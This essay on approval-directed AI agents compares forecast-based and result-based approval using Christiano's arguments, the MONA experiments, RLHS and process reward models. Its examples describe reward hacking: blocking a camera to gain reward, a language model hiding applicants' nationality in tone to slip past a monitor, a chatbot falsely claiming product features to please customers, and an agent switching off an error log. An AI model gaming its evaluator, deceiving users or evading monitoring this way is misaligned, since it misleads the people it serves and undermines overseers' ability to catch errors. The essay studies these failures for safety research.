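Christiano's argument for graceful failure depends on a system needing to know very little about people to avoid the worst actions. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he points out that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that a user would not approve of an action that kills him. A predictor would have to be wildly wrong about people to rate such an action highly, so in this respect a slightly wrong predictor is much safer than a slightly wrong goal.

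The argument is convincing for actions that are obviously terrible, but it doesn't cover Z, which a predictor that understands Hugh perfectly would rate highly. Developers also can't assume that Arthur will rarely take actions like Z, because Arthur takes the top-rated action, and an action is more likely to be top-rated if Hugh overrates it.

The harmful plan that Arthur found among a thousand was an extreme case, but ordinary rating errors also matter more as the number of options grows. Suppose every action is really worth 0.5, and ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest rating will be about 0.15 too high among ten actions and about 0.32 too high among a thousand. This error is harmless here because all the actions are equally good, but when actions differ in value, a wider search gives overrated ones more chances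 to be chosen. Arthur has much more opportunity to find actions that Hugh overrates if it can propose any plan it can write in three paragraphs than if it picks one of five buttons.

Commenters disagree about how worrying this is. Optimists about approval-directed agents stress that Arthur does what a learned predictor recommends and was not selected for obtaining a high signal. They argue that seeking resources or deceiving an overseer takes a very particular policy, which training for long-run reward reliably produces but random errors in a predictor almost never would. They therefore expect a poor predictor to make Arthur clumsy rather than hostile.

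A critic whom IssaRice quotes replies that "approval-maximization is still taking the action that argmaxes some score", meaning the action that scores highest. The critic adds that the same problems may return unless somebody specifies a different procedure. Others go further and argue that a system motivated to get high evaluations is looking for inputs that fool the evaluator, whether or not anyone intended this.

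Both sides describe a real form of selection. The optimists mean selection during training, and they are right that no long-run reward shaped the choices of the look-up version of Arthur. The critics mean the selection Arthur makes when it acts, by comparing all its options and taking the one rated highest. Arthur makes this comparison however carefully the predictor was trained. The optimists' point about random errors also assumes that errors must produce a whole hostile policy to do harm, but in the table, one overrated action is enough to lose the records.

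The critics' strongest claim seems too strong, because any agent that evaluates plans depends on some evaluator. The agent that uses its own forecasts takes Y because its world model rates Y at 0.95, and a wide enough search will also find plans that the model overrates. Whether that is safer than relying on Hugh depends on which evaluator is harder to fool. Critics respond that an agent that cares about the records themselves has no reason to look for plans that fool its world model, whereas an agent that cares about evaluations has a reason to look for plans that fool its evaluator. That difference would matter if the agent's search learned from experience which proposals please its evaluator. But a program that only scores a fixed list of actions searches the same way in both cases.

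Christiano addresses this worry in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*. He imagines a system that usually acts without asking, while the overseer reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions before it carries them out. The system chooses the action that would get the highest approval if reviewed. He acknowledges that approval is a proxy for good consequences and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The top-rated action might rely on a misunderstanding or on persuasion that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing it could compromise the overseer's computer.

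The review helps catch the predictor's errors. If the predicted rating for an action is 0.9 and the real Hugh gives it 0.2, the developers learn that something is wrong. With a review rate of 2%, an error that recurs in 100 actions has about a 13% chance of never being reviewed. But the review does little about a single irreversible action, which has a 98% chance of not being reviewed. And it can't catch Z at all, because the real Hugh also rates Z 0.8.

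Christiano's other defences are meant for cases like Z. He notes that rating actions instead of outcomes narrows the problem to misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer. He also suggests that comparably powerful AI systems could help the overseer judge an action, for example by arguing for rival proposals. In the office, a system arguing for Y could strengthen its case by showing Hugh the error reports about Z. By the earlier calculation, he needs to give that warning a weight of only one seventh. This defence fails if the systems share the same blind spot or cooperate against him. For attacks that would do irreversible damage before anyone could respond, Christiano proposes using slightly weaker systems beforehand to look for weaknesses in the rating process. His remaining defence is to have approval govern the internal steps as well.

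Christiano concludes that he has no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval is especially problematic, though he would be more comfortable with systems that did not use their ingenuity to exploit users. His optimism about Z seems reasonable if the overseer has the help he describes, but less so if the overseer works alone. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and his critics comes from how much help each expects the overseer to have.

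The size of an action also matters. IssaRice lists another of Christiano's replies, that an approval-directed agent searches over individual actions, so a sequence that ends in deceiving the overseer goes ahead only if the overseer approves each step when it comes up. If misleading Hugh takes five steps, and he would notice something odd about any one of them, the sequence stops at that step. IssaRice points out that this depends on what counts as one action, and Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. If Arthur proposes all five steps in one document, Hugh rates them only once and may miss the odd one.

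*MONA* therefore advises developers to keep each step well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. Steps can be long for weak systems, but the paper warns that the limit may be severe for strongly superhuman ones, and nobody knows where it lies.

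## Does it matter whether approval rests on forecasts or on observed results?

Hugh rates the clean-up program 0.8 because he trusts the brand. If Arthur ran it, Hugh would find the damaged files within days and rate the same action close to 0. A developer could train Arthur on these hindsight ratings instead. Arthur would then learn to avoid the program, but it would also learn to switch off the error log, because Hugh rates results higher when no log lists the damage.

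*MONA* reports experiments in which ratings based on results brought back tricks that short-sighted training had removed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that raters reward misleading advice when they judge it by the results they expect, and that showing them simulated results before they rate it makes the advice more honest.

### Training on the overseer's forecast

*MONA* reinforces each action by its immediate reward plus the overseer's foresight approval, which replaces the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add. Developers let the agent run through a whole task, split the record into single steps, and train on each step as if it were a complete task. The overseer can take as long as he likes to rate an action, but he must not base the rating on what the action went on to cause.

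*MONA* tests the quality of the forecast in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn nearly twice as much.

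The approval was calculated from a policy that does the task as intended, so each rating reflects how well a well-behaved agent would do after the move. With this approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that optimised over longer stretches learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera. Very inaccurate forecasts can be worse than none, for example when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with errors of that size.

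The difference is just as large for a neural network trained on the same game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With *MONA*'s rule, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

These results depend on approval from an overseer who already knows the right way to do the task. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple classifiers trained on samples of play. One predicts the probability of the intended behaviour, the other predicts the probability of cheating, and the approval is the first minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once.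 He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Heath's classifiers also learned from examples that somebody had already marked as cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the cases *MONA* is meant for, in which the overseer can't recognise the cheating.

### When results enter the rating

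The clearest evidence against using results comes from a loan application task in *MONA*. A language model reads an application, summarizes the relevant facts, and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. A second model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 point for hints of the applicant's nationality. The first model earns 1 point if its decision matches the record and loses 1 if it doesn't.

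The researchers deliberately biased the records. The applicant's cash flow predicts the recorded decision 70% of the time, but nationality predicts it every time because every accepted applicant is Welsh and every rejected one is English. The researchers wanted an agent that ignored nationality, and such an agent can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on the decision.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the summary credit for the decision that follows it. Agents trained this way scored above 0.4, though the monitor almost never objected. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio in its summary for the Welsh applicant, but warned in the English applicant's summary that the margin needed careful consideration. Agents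 trained by *MONA*'s rule on the same rewards scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect their performance.

The researchers then kept the one-step training but changed how they rated each summary. They had a frozen model, which was no longer learning, make the decision from the summary, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agents quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen model's decisions depended on the tone.

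One-step training gives an agent no reason to cooperate with its later self, but the agent can still gain by influencing whoever finishes the task. A further check suggests that such influence takes little sophistication. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning first used cues that the frozen model picked up almost as well as they did, and only later developed cues that worked better when the agents made the decision themselves.

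The frozen model's decisions accurately forecast the reward, which was a problem because summaries that hinted at nationality led to decisions that matched the records better. The overseer's narrower rating did not count this improvement, so it gave the agent no reason to hint at nationality.

### From the overseer's plan to full replay

*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table restates them for Hugh and Arthur.

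| How Hugh rates a step | Where the information about results comes from | What training can still reward |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts how he would finish the task himself and asks whether the step helps | His forecast of his own actions | Steps that look good to him but aren't |
| He predicts how useful the step will be if Arthur carries on | His forecast, without seeing what Arthur does next | The same, over a wider range of plans |
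| He asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster's knowledge | Tricks the forecaster expects to work but doesn't report |
| He finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The results of his own actions | Tricks he completes without realising, perhaps because the step nudged him |
| He lets Arthur finish the task in a simulator | Simulated results of Arthur's actions | Any trick that works in the simulator |
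| He lets Arthur finish the task in reality | Observed results | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

According to *MONA*, the method in the second row will probably be the right one in many cases. An overseer who approves only plans he could carry out himself will reject many good ones, since it is easier to evaluate a plan than to invent it. The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning, because Hugh would wait for the final reward, work out how much each step contributed to it, and call that his approval.

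A forecast can do the same damage as an observed result if it draws on knowledge that Hugh lacks. The prediction market shows this most clearly, because no one in it observes any results. In the loan task, traders who bet on the agent's final reward might notice that a summary hints at nationality and bet that it will score well. Hugh would see a high price, approve the summary and reinforce the trick without knowing about it.

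The two sums that Arthur might predict differ in the same way. In Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o), an action gets a high rating only if Hugh can see why its results would be good. In Σ P(o | a) · Uₕ(o), the forecast is someone else's, and an action can get a high rating for reasons Hugh has never considered. The second sum is more accurate if Uₕ is right about every outcome the action might produce. If Hugh would misjudge some outcomes, for example because the error log is off, the second sum also includes those mistakes.

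Heath tested only part of this range: the ideal overseer, two flawed versions of it, and the two kinds of learned classifier. None of these studies measured how safety changes step by step from forecasts to full replay. The loan experiment is one point near the outcome end, and it supports the ordering but does not establish it.

### The case for showing raters the results

Liang and colleagues start from the problem that, under foresight approval, an AI adviser's words can change what the rater expects. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer expects a better outcome and gives a higher rating. In the notation above, the advice changes Pₕ but not the real prospects. Training on such ratings then favours advice that makes people too optimistic.

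One remedy is to show the rater the result before asking for a rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a world model then simulates what happens, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement, and the customer rates the service with that knowledge. The chatbot can't change these simulated facts by exaggerating a product's features.

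The tests covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, there are three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the products' true features, but the customer can't. The customer's real benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement. If the product meets the requirement, her benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For each task, a large language model playing the customers provided 11,000 comparisons for training and validation.

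The table shows the results for one small chatbot, with customer ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| What the rater saw in training | Average rating | Average real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated results from a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated results from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three products had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. The last row of the table matters for the argument about distortion because it shows that most of the improvement remains when the chatbot's own model simulates the results,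 although it does so less accurately than the larger model. The improvement remains because the conversation can't influence that model's errors about the product.

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways, using a larger chatbot model and answers generated in advance. Right after the conversation, the ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for immediate training and barely changed for hindsight training, at 3.71. Real benefit averaged −0.16 and 0.43, respectively, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%.

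So participants could not tell good advice from bad when they first rated it, and better training on those first ratings would not have helped. This is strong evidence that foresight approval can fail in an ordinary commercial setting, even when the AI makes no long plan. The effect also carried over to subjects that the chatbots had not trained on. On tests for invented facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on first ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

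Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach the true value as the rater sees further into the future. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, a rater who sees N steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees nothing and about 0.05 for one who sees 50 steps. The proof assumes that the rater sees the true reward of each observed step. This holds for a television's resolution, which the buyer can check, but not for Tuesday's results in Hugh's office, where Arthur's action on Monday determines whether the damage appears in the log.

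### Reward models that forecast results by construction

Approval can also rest on results when no person rates anything. Developers training a model on mathematics often want a score for each step of a solution, but paying experts to check the steps is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct final answer, and a program can measure that potential.

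They take a partial solution, have a language model finish it eight times, and check the answers. The soft label for the latest step is the share of correct answers, so 3 correct answers out of 8 give 0.375. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They then train a reward model to predict the hard label, which they chose for convenience, from the problem and the steps so far.

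Training a 7-billion-parameter language model on these step scores raised its accuracy on school mathematics questions from 77.9% to 84.1%, while a reward that scored only complete solutions raised it to 81.8%. On harder competition questions, step scores raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and the complete-solution reward raised it to 31.3%. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes both kinds of label as common.

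Later work has focused on what these labels measure. Hard labels can overrate weak steps. If a step leads to a correct answer only one time in ten, there is still a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight attempts succeeds and the step counts as good. Soft labels are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 for a step that has an even chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes treating each label as a count, such as 3 successes in 8 trials, instead of as the exact probability of success.

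This noise resembles the luck that affects a single rating made after seeing how a decision turned out. A predictor trained on many such ratings learns something close to their average, so much of the luck cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though, such as Hugh's habit of overrating weeks that have no error log.

The labels also depend on which model finishes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained this way estimates the finishing model's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. A correct step may score badly if it leads to a calculation that the finishing model usually gets wrong, and a careless step may score well if that model usually repairs it.

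Some researchers therefore distinguish whether a step is correct from the chance of a correct final answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains on a separate label for each. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define step-level models by the chance of a correct final answer, but its own definition uses the correctness of the step.

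Whether step 3 of the objection holds depends on this choice. A reward model trained on the chance of success outputs a forecast of the result, so it clearly contains outcome information. If the system then takes the step with the highest score, it chooses by consequences. A model trained on correctness could in principle check each line of algebra without estimating whether the solution will reach the right answer, much as a person can judge an act by a rule without predicting its consequences.

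Result-based step labels are built almost the same way as the approval in the loan experiment, where a frozen model finished the task and the outcome became the rating. *MONA* therefore rules them out as a source of approval. The danger is smaller in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and there are no sensors to block. But a step that only states a lucky guess could still get a high label, since the model finishing the solution may repeat the guess.

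### Which signal can the system corrupt?

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because a different signal was unreliable in each experiment. In the shopping task, the chatbot could change the customer's forecast, while the simulated result was correct. In the loan task, the reward for the decision came from biased records, while the overseer's narrow rating did not encourage anything improper. Each experiment shows what happens when training relies on the signal that is easier to corrupt in that task, so neither shows that forecasts or results are better in general.

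*MONA* cites Liang and colleagues and makes a similar division. It treats misleading a user in one reply as a one-step trick, which its own rule can't prevent, and recommends other remedies, such as giving overseers better help. It reserves foresight approval for future systems that could carry out long plans beyond human understanding, and advises against using its method on today's systems, where monitoring can still catch most cheating. For the chatbots that concern Liang and colleagues, which companies already train on customer satisfaction, hindsight looks like the better choice.

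The office example shows both failures. Arthur can tidy the disk in the usual way, run the well-known clean-up program, or tidy the disk and switch off the error log. The first column gives each action's real value, which only an onlooker with all the facts would know.

| Action | Real value | Hugh's foresight rating | Hugh's hindsight rating | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the disk | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
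| Run the clean-up program | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tidy the disk and switch off the log | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |

Plain tidying is the best action, but foresight approval selects the clean-up program and hindsight approval selects switching off the log. With these invented numbers, foresight approval does far more harm, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for hindsight approval.

However, Hugh is more likely to discover some of these errors than others. If he approves the clean-up program in advance, he will soon see the damaged files, and the developers can correct his ratings or the predictor. If training on results leads Arthur to switch off the log, the week's results look good to Hugh and he has no reason to investigate. More training then makes the behaviour more common. This difference is the best argument for foresight approval in powerful systems, though it assumes that the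 office can survive the mistakes Hugh makes when he approves actions in advance.

Developers could also combine the signals by taking the lower of the two ratings. This would stop Arthur from running the clean-up program, because the results were bad. He would still switch off the log, which would score 0.05 higher than plain tidying. If Hugh had been more suspicious of that change and rated it 0.5 beforehand, Arthur would have tidied instead. The combination therefore protects Hugh only from tricks that look somewhat worse to him beforehand than the honest alternative. Neither *MONA* nor Liang and colleagues tested such a rule.

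The choice of rating matters even if Arthur only looks up predicted ratings and never trains on them. Suppose the log was off by chance in some past weeks, and Hugh rated those weeks highly. A predictor trained on these hindsight ratings would give switching off the log a high score, so Arthur would do it. Arthur can find more such tricks through reinforcement learning, which tries new actions and keeps whatever produces good-looking results, whereas a look-up system can choose only actions that its predictor already rates highly based on past examples.
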